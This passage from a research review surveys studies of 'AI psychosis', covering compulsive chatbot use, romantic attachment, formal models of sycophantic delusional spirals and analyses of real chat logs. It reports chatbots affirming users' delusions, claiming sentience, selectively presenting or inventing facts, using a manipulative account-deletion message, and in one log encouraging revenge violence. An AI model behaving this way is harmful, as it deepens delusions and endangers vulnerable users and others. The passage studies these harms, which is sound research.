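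| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Compulsive, open-ended questioning at the expense of responsibilities and well-being | Conflict with other activities (6 of 9) |

The epistemic rabbit hole most closely resembles the progression from practical tasks to fixation, because it grows out of looking things up. One user found a chatbot's answers far more addictive than ordinary browsing, and noticed the problem only when their head hurt and their thinking had become foggy. The resemblance is partial, because although these users could not stop asking questions, Shen and colleagues do not describe them as having developed a grand theory or lost touch with reality.

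This type accounts for only 6 per cent of the 224 entries that the researchers assigned to one of the three types. The way they collected the entries probably makes it look rarer than it is. They found forums by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked", "dependence" and "obsession". Someone who believes they have solved a problem in physics is unlikely to use those words about the experience, at least while they still believe it. The researchers then took up to 100 promising posts from each forum, so each type's share depends heavily on which forums they included. They dropped r/singularity, a forum about advanced AI, because it yielded too few relevant posts.

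The collection stopped at the end of April 2025, whereas most of the harms reported to the Human Line Project began between April and September of that year. The 6 per cent therefore cannot be used to estimate how often compulsive use takes this form. Grand theories are much more prominent in the Stanford interviews, but these cannot be used for an estimate either, because Yang and colleagues recruited people who had been through a delusional spiral.

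### Why people did not notice

Tolerance, a standard sign of addiction, means needing more and more of something to get the same effect. Shen and colleagues did not find it in its usual form. Some users mentioned spending more time with chatbots, but a more prominent pattern was using them in more ways. People opened several conversations at once, handed over a wider range of tasks, or turned to the chatbot for new kinds of emotional support. Someone tracking only the time spent could miss this, and each new use may seem reasonable on its own.

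Chatbot use could also look like work. Users in the rabbit-hole group tried to convince themselves that they were being "productive". The people in the Stanford study who were writing code or developing algorithms could tell themselves the same thing, because some of what they were doing was real work.

Reports to the Human Line Project differed depending on whether the affected person or someone else gave the account. Morrin and colleagues had pairs of raters look for loss of insight, meaning that the person did not recognise that something was wrong with their beliefs or behaviour. The raters found it in 60.0 per cent of second-hand accounts but only 22.1 per cent of first-hand ones. Compulsive use, however, was described in 21.1 per cent of first-hand accounts and only 4.4 per cent of second-hand ones. A plausible reason is that people can notice that they are failing to put the phone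 down, but a delusion feels true to the person who has it.

The first-hand accounts and the relatives' accounts describe different people, so they cannot show how the same person's illness looked to that person and to a relative. Relatives may have written mainly about severe cases, and 27 per cent of their accounts mentioned continuing symptoms, compared with 6 per cent of first-hand accounts. People who report their own delusion to a support group have usually begun to doubt it, so those who still have no doubts are largely missing from the first-hand accounts.

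Friends and relatives noticed, but often only after the person had withdrawn from them. Isolation appeared in 84.4 per cent of the second-hand accounts and 30.5 per cent of the first-hand ones. Part of that gap may exist because the questionnaire asked relatives directly whether the person had withdrawn from others. One participant in the Stanford study tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral, much as Brooks had asked ChatGPT for reality checks. Interviews after the event cannot establish whether these users could have detected the flattery at the time, which would have to be tested in experiments.

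### Staying, leaving and recovering

Some people carry on because the chatbot is still useful. "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them," one of the Stanford participants said. Unlike a gambling site, a chatbot may be a tool they rely on to write, code or study. If they keep it for those purposes, they can easily return to the conversation that caused the trouble.

Other users struggle with attachment to the chatbot. When OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT in August 2025, members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote about grief. One had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to the old model and get the companion back. This fits the definition of emotional dependence. Yet 25.8 per cent of posts expressed a plan to continue the relationship, and only 0.7 per cent expressed an intention to cut down or quit.

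Product design can make it harder to quit. Shen and colleagues quote the message that Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, displayed to users who tried to delete their accounts. It warned that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared". One user in the sample found the message manipulative.

Many users who want to stop try more than once. For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), Zhu, Coifman and Jin used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums, r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. They assigned 176 posts to a theme of addiction and dependency and 153 to one of relapse, recovery and support. Because one of the forums exists to help people quit, these counts can't be used to estimate how often users in general relapse.

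Shen and colleagues found 79 entries in which users rated an approach they had tried. The most common was to cut down or stop, often by deleting the app or the account. Users called this helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. One person repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still could not stop using it. Replacing the chatbot with something similar seemed to work better for people hooked on roleplay. In 18 of the 19 entries about hobbies or other outlets, such as drawing, gaming or writing the stories themselves, users reported that these helped.

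Among people who rated making real connections, all four who were attached to a companion found it helpful, and none of the three roleplayers did. These numbers are very small, and people who have overcome their compulsion may be more eager to post about it. The rabbit-hole group had only 13 entries, so the study offers little guidance for people whose compulsion began with asking questions.

Recovery from delusion is harder to trace. One Stanford participant described starting to do things that had "nothing to do with technology". Among the 185 Human Line Project cases, raters found that only eight reports clearly mentioned recovery, all of them first-hand, and 30 clearly mentioned continuing symptoms. Most reports did not make the outcome clear, so these counts do not show what share of people recovered.

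### How groups shape the stories

The press had been writing about "AI psychosis" and delusional spirals for months before the Stanford interviews began. The participants had joined a community for people with that experience, and the researchers asked them to make sense of their experience in retrospect. Someone who has read many accounts that start with work and end in delusion may remember their own experience in that order, and may forget earlier personal conversations that didn't lead to anything.

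Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that newcomers to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI introduce themselves with recognisably similar stories, in which the relationship developed "organically" and the user never went looking for it. Many also explain in advance that they are not lonely or desperate.

The two communities disagree about whether the chatbot harmed them, but members of both have a reason to emphasise that their use began innocently. An innocent beginning lets people in a support group place more of the responsibility on the product, and it helps people in a companionship forum answer the suspicion that they turned to a machine because nobody else wanted their company. Their agreement that their use began with ordinary tasks is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

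Some of the same people may also have contributed to several studies, because *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) drew many of its participants from a support group too. Someone like the father who asked ChatGPT about his son's illness and ended up confiding in it probably wouldn't appear in any of these studies, because he had no reason to join a support group or a companionship forum.

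## Theories and formal models of the feedback loop

Case reports and interviews can show that someone moved from practical use to fixation, but they rarely show why. Psychiatrists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed explanations, most of which involve a feedback loop between user and chatbot. Some of these explanations are verbal, and others are mathematical models in which researchers can remove the chatbot's agreeableness and see whether false beliefs still develop.

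### Bidirectional belief amplification

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm comes from an interaction between human biases and chatbot flaws, and that neither explains it alone. They call this interaction bidirectional belief amplification. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Two members of the group have seen similar dynamics in UK clinics, among people with emerging psychosis or mania. The paper discloses that three members work for Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind.

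People favour information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias), reason towards comforting conclusions (motivated reasoning), seek out like-minded company, and attribute human qualities to machines (anthropomorphism). On the chatbot's side, the group lists sycophancy, human-like design, a confident tone even when the content is false, and role play, in which the chatbot adapts its character to the conversation so far.

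Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their colleagues went to lunch without them, and wonders whether it was deliberate. Confirmation bias leads them to mention the details that suggest it was. The chatbot tends to accept their interpretation, and its fluent reply sounds like the opinion of a knowledgeable outsider. If they have come to see the chatbot as a friend, they trust that opinion more. They become more certain and write a more suspicious message. The chatbot's next reply is based partly on that message, so it fits a more suspicious user. A memory feature can then carry the suspicion into later conversations.

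The account covers attachment as well as delusion, because the same loop can strengthen the belief that the chatbot is a companion, and the person may then spend less time with people who would disagree. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge having little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes users easier to persuade. In one study they cite, people's beliefs about general knowledge shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. This fits the idea that practical use builds trust, because good help with everyday tasks would make a chatbot seem competent whether or not it seemed like a person.

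To demonstrate the loop, the group had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play both user and chatbot in 300 ten-turn conversations. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia, and all began with the missed lunch. The chatbot had one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of the model scored every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other, even after the researchers controlled for the pairing of characters, the stage of the conversation and each side's own earlier level. The effect was slightly larger from user to chatbot (coefficient 0.45) than from chatbot to user (0.37).

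This shows that the model adapts to paranoia in the text it receives. As Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, it reveals little about people, because the "users" were also language models. The researchers also gave the chatbot its character in advance, assuming that a long conversation might produce something similar, but did not test whether it would. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) applies a statistical model of the loop to real conversations.

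Augustin and colleagues consider the loop plausible but object to comparing it with folie à deux, in which a dominant person classically passes an existing delusion to someone else. A chatbot has no beliefs to pass on, so they think it more accurate to say that the delusion develops gradually as the user and chatbot interact.

### A cycle that begins with mundane use

Dohnány and colleagues' loop can start from any belief a user mentions. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, published in June by Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), describes a cycle that "often begins with mundane use", for work, education or entertainment. The cycle then closely follows the progression that Morrin's group described, and Olisaeloka and colleagues cite that group's preprint for the change of subject. They add that loneliness, stress and a lack of human support make the person more likely to continue.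 In their account, users share odd ideas that they might have kept from a friend because they do not fear the chatbot's judgement, and the chatbot affirms these ideas or invents support for them. Over time, neutral events take on a deep personal meaning.

The paper therefore adds detail to the claim but no independent evidence for it. An earlier paper, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), likewise proposes four phases that start with benign use. In its account, belief amplification begins while the ideas may still look harmless.

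Olisaeloka and colleagues also allow for the reverse path, in which existing or unrecognised symptoms lead to heavy chatbot use, and this use then worsens the symptoms. They describe the whole cycle as probabilistic. This makes it realistic but hard to refute, because it fits both patients who fell ill first and patients who used the chatbot first. Only the proportion of patients on each path could be evidence for or against it, and they do not estimate that proportion.

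### An ideal reasoner and a sycophantic chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (February 2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked whether a perfectly logical user, who is not prone to careless or wishful thinking, would be safe from delusional spirals. An ideal Bayesian changes her confidence in a claim by exactly the amount that new evidence justifies, given her assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

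The model concerns a single claim, H, which is either true or false. In the researchers' example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are safe (H = 1, the truth) or dangerous (H = 0). Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 30 per cent of rounds.
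2. The chatbot draws a few relevant facts, each of which may point either way. In the simulations it draws two, and each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π (its degree of sycophancy), it sends whichever reply will most increase her belief in the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent the fact. Otherwise it picks one of the facts at random and reports it accurately.
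4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

new p(H) ∝ p′(reply | facts) × p(facts | H) × old p(H)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is her belief before the reply. The middle term is how likely the facts would be if H were true or false. The term p′ is her idea of how the chatbot picks its replies, which may be wrong. In the basic version, she assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. With the chosen settings, each reply that points to danger multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and each one that points to safety divides them by 1.5.

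In Chandra and colleagues' model, a delusional spiral is a conversation in which the simulated user's belief in a false claim keeps rising. They call the spiral catastrophic if she becomes at least 99 per cent confident of the claim within 100 rounds. She starts at 50 per cent, so reaching 99 per cent takes twelve more replies pointing to danger than to safety.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy (π). Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot (π = 0), significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and occurred in half of the conversations at π = 1, where every reply supports what the user has just said, regardless of the facts. The chatbot's replies are never chosen to convince the user of any particular claim. In ten sample conversations at π = 0.8, some users quickly became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood,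 although all started from the same point.

For comparison, the researchers simulated a chatbot that made up replies at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer at every level above zero. So false information alone can mislead this user. Sycophancy makes spirals more likely because one misleading reply changes what she says next, which prompts another reply in the same direction.

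### How true facts can mislead

Chandra and colleagues found in simulations that a chatbot can cause spirals even if it states only true facts. When sycophantic, their simulated chatbot picked the true fact that best supported the user's opinion. Spirals became less common than when the chatbot could invent facts, but they still increased with π, and the increase was significant even at π = 0.1.

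The model's settings explain why. A fact drawn at random points to danger 40 per cent of the time, but when the chatbot has two facts to choose from, at least one points to danger 64 per cent of the time. If the user voices the false belief and the chatbot is always sycophantic, nearly two-thirds of its replies will support her, even though every reply is true. When she voices the true belief, the chatbot's choice of facts favours that belief instead. Once she thinks danger is more than about 71 per cent likely, the average reply pushes her further towards the false belief.

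Later papers model such tipping points directly. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) uses equations for change over time to show sycophantic feedback amplifying a person's initial perception beyond a critical threshold. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) examines when the shift becomes irreversible and how evidence could undo it. A threshold might explain why some users noticed nothing wrong until late, but locating a real person's threshold would require measurements of people.

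An invented example shows how much the selection of facts matters when a belief starts out weak. A user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that she has made an important discovery. The chatbot tells her five true facts in favour of the discovery, one at a time. A fact chosen impartially would have a 60 per cent chance of being favourable if the discovery is real and a 30 per cent chance if it is not. If she assumes the chatbot chose its facts impartially, each one doubles her odds, and after five they are 32 to 9, or about 78 per cent.

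Now suppose she realises that the chatbot looked through several facts each time and passed on a favourable one. It could probably have found one even if the discovery were worthless, so each fact should raise her confidence less.

| Facts she thinks the chatbot chose from each time | Effect of each favourable fact on the odds | Her belief after five facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | × 2.00 | 78% |
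| 3 | × 1.42 | 39% |
| 10 | × 1.03 | 11% |

If she thinks the chatbot would always find something favourable, she should stay at 10 per cent. She hears the same five facts in every case, and only her assumption about how the chatbot chose them differs.

### When the user knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues also modeled an informed user, who has been warned about sycophancy. She knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how sycophantic hers is (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then infers both π and the truth from the replies.

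The warning made catastrophic spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy, but between π = 0.1 and π = 0.5 they remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. When a chatbot is very sycophantic, the user can tell, because its replies so plainly follow her opinions. She stops relying on it and her confidence stays near 50 per cent, so she avoids the delusion but learns almost nothing. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous because it is useful often enough to keep her trust.

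Restricting the chatbot to true facts did not remove the remaining risk. For an informed user, the factual chatbot was more misleading than the one that could invent things, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention. The researchers compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the strategy. They also note that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but continued to spiral.

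The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title covers two different users. One reasoned perfectly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot was impartial, and fared badly. The informed user made sound assumptions, and probability theory limits how often she can be misled. If she starts undecided, she will wrongly reach 99 per cent confidence in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the kinds of chatbot she considered possible. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from wrongly trusting the chatbot to be impartial.

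This suggests how practical use could matter, although Chandra and colleagues did not simulate it. Someone who asks for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula usually has no opinion for the chatbot to flatter, and can see whether the answer works. After months of good answers, she might reasonably conclude that the chatbot is close to impartial. If she then asked about a theory of her own, she would start out like the user who had no warning, trusting the chatbot on a subject where it is much more likely to flatter her.

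The model shows that sycophancy can be enough to cause a spiral, but it cannot show that sycophancy caused any real one. The researchers chose the settings to be plausible but otherwise arbitrary, so the simulated rates do not estimate how many people come to harm. They acknowledge that they modelled only belief and left out excessive time spent with the chatbot and withdrawal from other people. Later experiments have measured how agreeable replies affect real users.

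### Hallucinating with a chatbot

These models treat user and chatbot as separate parties that exchange evidence. Philosophers who study distributed cognition instead hold that thinking can extend to tools and other people. Their standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot instead. If the chatbot adds an invented museum to the list of his favourite places, on this view Otto misremembers rather than merely receiving a false statement, and the error belongs to the joint process of Otto and the chatbot.

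Osler is most interested in the case where the user supplies the error. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, a British teenager, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He believed he was an assassin from the Star Wars films, and doctors later judged that he was psychotic. For weeks he had discussed the plan with a Replika companion he called Sarai, which replied that he was well trained and that the plan was viable.

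Osler argues that Chail used Sarai to develop and store his plans, as he might once have used a journal, and also experienced it as someone who approved of them. People often check their sense of reality with others, for instance by asking whether anyone else can hear a ringing noise. A chatbot can seem to provide that check while taking the user's own version of events as its starting point. In Osler's example, a user asks Claude how to recover an inheritance that their mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, and Claude accepts the story and suggests consulting a lawyer.

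This exposes a limit to the factual chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model, which can select from facts about the world. When users talk about themselves, a chatbot often has only their word. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), Osler points out that a chatbot cannot check whether someone who is nervous about tomorrow's presentation really has one to give. Nobody would want to use it if it required proof. She also compares chatbots with cults, which can also sustain delusions. Joining a cult takes effort, and its members have their own view of the world, whereas a chatbot is always available and keeps the user at the centre.

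Osler suggests, more speculatively, that Sarai's approval helped turn Chail's belief into action. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often do not act on their delusions, but Chail did. A single case cannot establish whether Sarai's approval had this effect, because some people acted on delusions long before chatbots existed. The broader framework is also hard to test, since it mainly concerns where a delusion is located. Osler accepts that readers can reject the framework and still take the interaction seriously.

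### Old delusions and new roles

In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson see AI psychosis as a familiar illness in a contemporary form and give the chatbot a smaller role. They do worry that it can reinforce a delusion. Therapists combine support with gentle confrontation, but a chatbot that mostly agrees provides little confrontation. If Carlbring and Andersson are right, many of those affected would have become ill anyway, with delusions about something else.

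Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, start from the stress-vulnerability model, a long-standing theory in which psychosis develops when stress acts on an existing predisposition. They treat the chatbot as a new source of stress. In their literature review, Diel and colleagues note that a chatbot's constant availability may lead users to sleep less and withdraw from other people, both of which are risk factors for psychosis. This harm would not depend on what the chatbot said. Several of the clinical cases involve lost sleep, though it does not explain the Danish student's case.

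Different mechanisms may operate in different people, so Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous sort cases by the chatbot's role. Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, explains their four categories in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). As a catalyst, the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them. As an amplifier, it worsens an existing condition, for instance by keeping a patient awake all night with a make-believe romance. As a co-author, it develops a harmful story with the user over time and encourages risky acts, as in Chail's case. When the chatbot is only the object of the delusion, taking it away would probably not stop the illness.

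Torous thinks the catalyst role is very rare, because the wave of patients he expected from news reports never reached his clinic. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) applied the categories to 28 patients in Tennessee whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. It classed the chatbot as an amplifier for 18 patients, an object for six, a catalyst for three and a co-author for none. One fitted no category. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, and the raters usually concluded that symptoms had begun before the chatbot made them worse. This fits the reverse path better than the idea that chatbots make healthy people ill.

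These figures are limited because the raters worked from clinicians' notes without chat logs, where co-authorship would be easiest to see. The study also included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, which excludes people like Brooks. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* counts the reinforcement of symptoms that precede a full illness as amplification, so a more thorough patient history could change a case from catalyst to amplifier. The roles can also overlap. The Danish student's psychiatrists regarded ChatGPT as necessary for his illness, which would make it a catalyst, but the log shows that it was also a co-author, developing "the Herd" with him.

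### The amplification spiral

Augustin and colleagues propose that sycophancy combines with two other chatbot tendencies in an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have been through one. The first is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's wording and sentence structure. The second is hyperpersonalised generation, in which it builds new content from the user's history and ideas.

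In one case reported in the press, a man asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. ChatGPT sycophantically agreed that the receipt deserved a full analysis. It then claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol, which added new material from his own life to his suspicions. Chandra and colleagues' model does not capture this kind of growth, because its chatbot can only change how confident the user is in one fixed claim.

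There is separate evidence for each of the three tendencies. In 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, for example, the model adapted to the user's language mostly at the start, while users adapted to the model's more gradually. Nobody has shown that closer alignment makes delusions more likely, or that the three tendencies work together as proposed. Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis, and it does not by itself explain why only a minority of users are affected.

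### Who should be at risk

The accounts differ in whom they expect to come to harm, and almost none of them requires practical use to come first.

| Account | Who should be most at risk | Must practical use come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Dohnány and colleagues | People with psychosis, who tend to draw firm conclusions from little evidence; socially anxious or isolated people; to a milder degree, anyone | No |
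| Olisaeloka and colleagues | People with mental health problems, little support or an inflated idea of what AI knows | Often, but illness can come first |
| Chandra and colleagues | Anyone who takes the replies as impartial, especially if already inclined to believe the false claim | No |
| Osler | People with delusions and people who are lonely; subtler distortions in everyone | No, but everyday reliance deepens the chatbot's influence |
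| *AI psychosis is not a new threat* | People already prone to psychosis | No |
| Flathers, Roux and Torous | Mostly people with existing or emerging illness; rarely, people with no history | No |
| Augustin and colleagues | People with psychosis, or healthy people open to the kind of influence found in cults | No, but long, personal exchanges matter |

The theories disagree most about people with no vulnerability. If Carlbring and Andersson are right, chatbots should change the content of delusions, and perhaps their severity, more than the number of people who have them. If a chatbot can mislead even an ideal reasoner, false convictions should also appear in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Both could be true, because a person can hold a false conviction without being psychotic. Brooks, who gave up his belief soon after he found outside evidence against it, resembles the misled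 reasoner more than a patient with schizophrenia.

### The missing change of topic

The mathematical models and simulations leave out the middle of the progression from practical tasks to fixation. They do not show why someone who came for help with a thesis or a spreadsheet would begin to talk about their diary or the nature of reality. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user and chatbot discuss a single claim throughout. Dohnány and colleagues start their simulated conversations with a suspicion, and mention only briefly that a person's uses for a chatbot may shift over time. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* starts from a perception that the user already has.

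The model by Chandra and colleagues also leaves out return visits. It fixes every conversation at 100 rounds, so agreement cannot make the user stay longer or come back sooner. The model therefore does not cover compulsive use, and it does not represent attachment either. Dohnány and colleagues measured neither, because they scored their simulated conversations only for paranoia.

The change of topic matters because it takes the user from answers that are easy to check to answers that are not. A model of the whole progression would have to specify what prompts the change and whether the user or the chatbot introduces the new subject. If trust built on practical tasks prompts the change, the early use contributes to the progression, but if loneliness or the first signs of illness prompt it, the practical tasks may merely have come first.

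## Analysis of real chat logs

Researchers can use chat logs to test some of the theories' claims. If a chatbot's false statements strengthen a user's beliefs, the user should write more delusional messages after those statements. If practical use leads to personal talk, practical topics should come before personal ones in the log. A team based mainly at Stanford University has published two studies of logs from people who say that chatbots harmed them. These studies provide much evidence about how users and chatbots influence each other, but little about the change from practical to personal topics. Other researchers have looked for that change in the chat histories of ordinary users.

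### What nineteen logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* draws on logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Many came from a support group, and others had appeared in widely read press stories. Yang and colleagues may also have interviewed some of them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

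To describe so much text, the researchers defined 28 kinds of message, called codes, and used a language model to apply them. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, relationships, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. For example, a user's message counts as delusional if it endorses something impossible or extremely implausible and seems sincere rather than fictional or joking. The model scored how clearly each message fitted a code from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. The researchers set a cut-off score for each code, usually 7 or 9.

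They then checked the results against human judgement on 560 messages, 20 for each code. Three people rated every message. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.613, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's agreement with the human majority was slightly lower, at 0.566, and it gave the same answer as the majority for 77.9 per cent of the messages.

Most of its mistakes were false positives. It missed only eight of the 191 messages that the human majority matched to a code, but it flagged 116 others that the majority did not. Half of the test messages came from those it had already flagged. In the other half, which the researchers picked at random, it flagged 49 and the human majority flagged 25. The published rates are therefore probably too high overall, though some codes are much more reliable than others.

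| Code | Share of that party's messages | Flagged test messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
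| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The percentages are averages across participants, so each person counts equally and the heaviest user, who supplied 31 per cent of all the messages, does not dominate the results. The figure for sentience is fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance is not, because people rejected most of the examples that the language model had flagged.

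The study is best known for finding that chatbots displayed sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of their messages, and that more than 45 per cent of all messages showed signs of delusion. Both categories are broad. Sycophancy includes restating what the user has just said, which any attentive assistant might do. Signs of delusion include talk of consciousness or "awakening", and a chatbot's claims to abilities it lacks. Without logs from heavy users who came to no harm, nobody can tell how far these rates exceed the normal level. The researchers warn against using their codes to decide whether a log is delusional.

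The logs also come mostly from one generation of chatbot. Ten participants mainly used GPT-4o and one mainly used GPT-5, but the researchers could not identify the language model behind the other eight logs. They also found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 conversations, but had too few of them to compare the two models.

Many of the participants may have been vulnerable. In 15 of the 19 logs, the language model flagged at least five messages as the user saying they had a mental disorder, diagnosed either by a doctor or by themselves. Human reviewers confirmed only six of the ten flagged messages they checked, and the researchers had no medical records. Even so, the logs give little support to the idea that most participants had no previous difficulties.

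### Attachment and delusion in the same logs

All 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person and expressed friendship or affection for it, and 15 expressed romantic interest. The researchers noticed two groups. One became friends with the chatbot while working with it on fantastical technologies, and the other had romantic relationships with it, often including erotic roleplay.

Romantic talk tended to be mutual. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it too, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. But delusional messages from the user were only 0.4 times as likely as usual, so even among people who experienced both, attachment and delusion tended to dominate different stretches of conversation. The baseline for these comparisons is the average across all the logs, including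 those of people who never talked about romance, so part of each ratio reflects which participant was writing rather than what they had just written.

The researchers manually checked every message that seemed to express suicidal or violent thoughts and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3 per cent.

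The figures for the chatbot's replies are less certain than the counts of users' messages, because only the language model classified the replies. People checked ten replies that the model had flagged as facilitating violence and ten it had flagged as discouraging violence, and they agreed with three in each group. Some replies clearly encouraged violence, however. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then take revenge.

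### Romance and the length of a conversation

The researchers also asked whether certain messages were followed by longer conversations. They used a regression, a method for estimating how one quantity varies with others, and ran it separately for each code:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message fits the code, otherwise 0) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

*b* is how many more messages tend to follow a message that fits the code than one that does not, at the same relative point in a conversation. On average, romantic messages from either the user or the chatbot preceded more than twice as many further messages as other messages did. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, claimed abilities it lacked or spoke of grand significance also preceded longer exchanges.

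The regression shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, but it is hard to establish from this that romance kept people talking, because the regression controls for position as a fraction of the conversation. A message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages after it, while one halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100, so comparing messages at the same fraction largely compares total length. The result could be the same if romance did nothing to prolong conversations and people became romantic after talking for hours. A better test would take conversations that had all reached, say, their hundredth message, and compare how long they continued with and without romance.

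Differences between participants could also produce the pattern. Among the 14 people who supplied more than one conversation, the median conversation length ranged from six messages to 196. If the people with the longest conversations were also the most romantic, romance would predict longer conversations even if no individual message had any effect. The researchers adjusted the margins of error for similarity between messages from the same person, but this does not remove the differences between people.

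The subject of a conversation affects its length among ordinary users too. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that greetings and chit-chat averaged 1.05 turns and translation 1.35, while conversations about learning, advice and reflection tended to be longer. Length is only a rough measure of engagement, and an even rougher one of compulsive use, because a person may end one conversation and immediately open another.

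### Four pathways of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, an April 2026 preprint by several of the same researchers, used these logs to examine whether chatbots influence users' delusions or merely echo them. The same language-model method had labelled 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' as delusional. The researchers asked how well earlier delusional messages predicted later ones, which bears directly on the loop that Dohnány and colleagues call bidirectional belief amplification.

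Their statistical model has four pathways. The chatbot can influence the user, the user can influence the chatbot, and each can influence their or its own later messages. Along each pathway, a delusional message leaves a trace that fades as the conversation continues. Nobody can observe these traces directly, so the researchers estimated them from the pattern of messages. This is what makes it a "latent state" model. For the user, it works like this:

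log-odds that the user's message is delusional = user's baseline + β₁ × (trace left by the chatbot) + β₂ × (trace left by the user)

The equation for the chatbot has the same form. Log-odds are another way of expressing a probability, and adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. At every turn, each trace changes by this rule:

new trace = e^(−λ) × (old trace + any new delusional messages)

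The β values describe how strong an influence is, and λ is the rate at which it fades. The half-life is the time an influence takes to fall by half, counted in the recipient's turns. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the average estimates and show the effect of one delusional message on its own.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Odds of delusion in the next message | Odds three messages on |
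|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 | × 1.7 | × 1.1 |
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 | × 1.8 | × 1.0 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.24 | 2.54 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |

The researchers conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on the user is weaker at first but lasts longer. The first claim is not well supported, because the estimate of the average user's immediate effect, 2.57, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3.16 to 8.31, which includes zero. The average is hard to estimate precisely from only 19 people, whose individual estimates on this pathway varied enormously. The preprint nevertheless describes all four pathways as significant.

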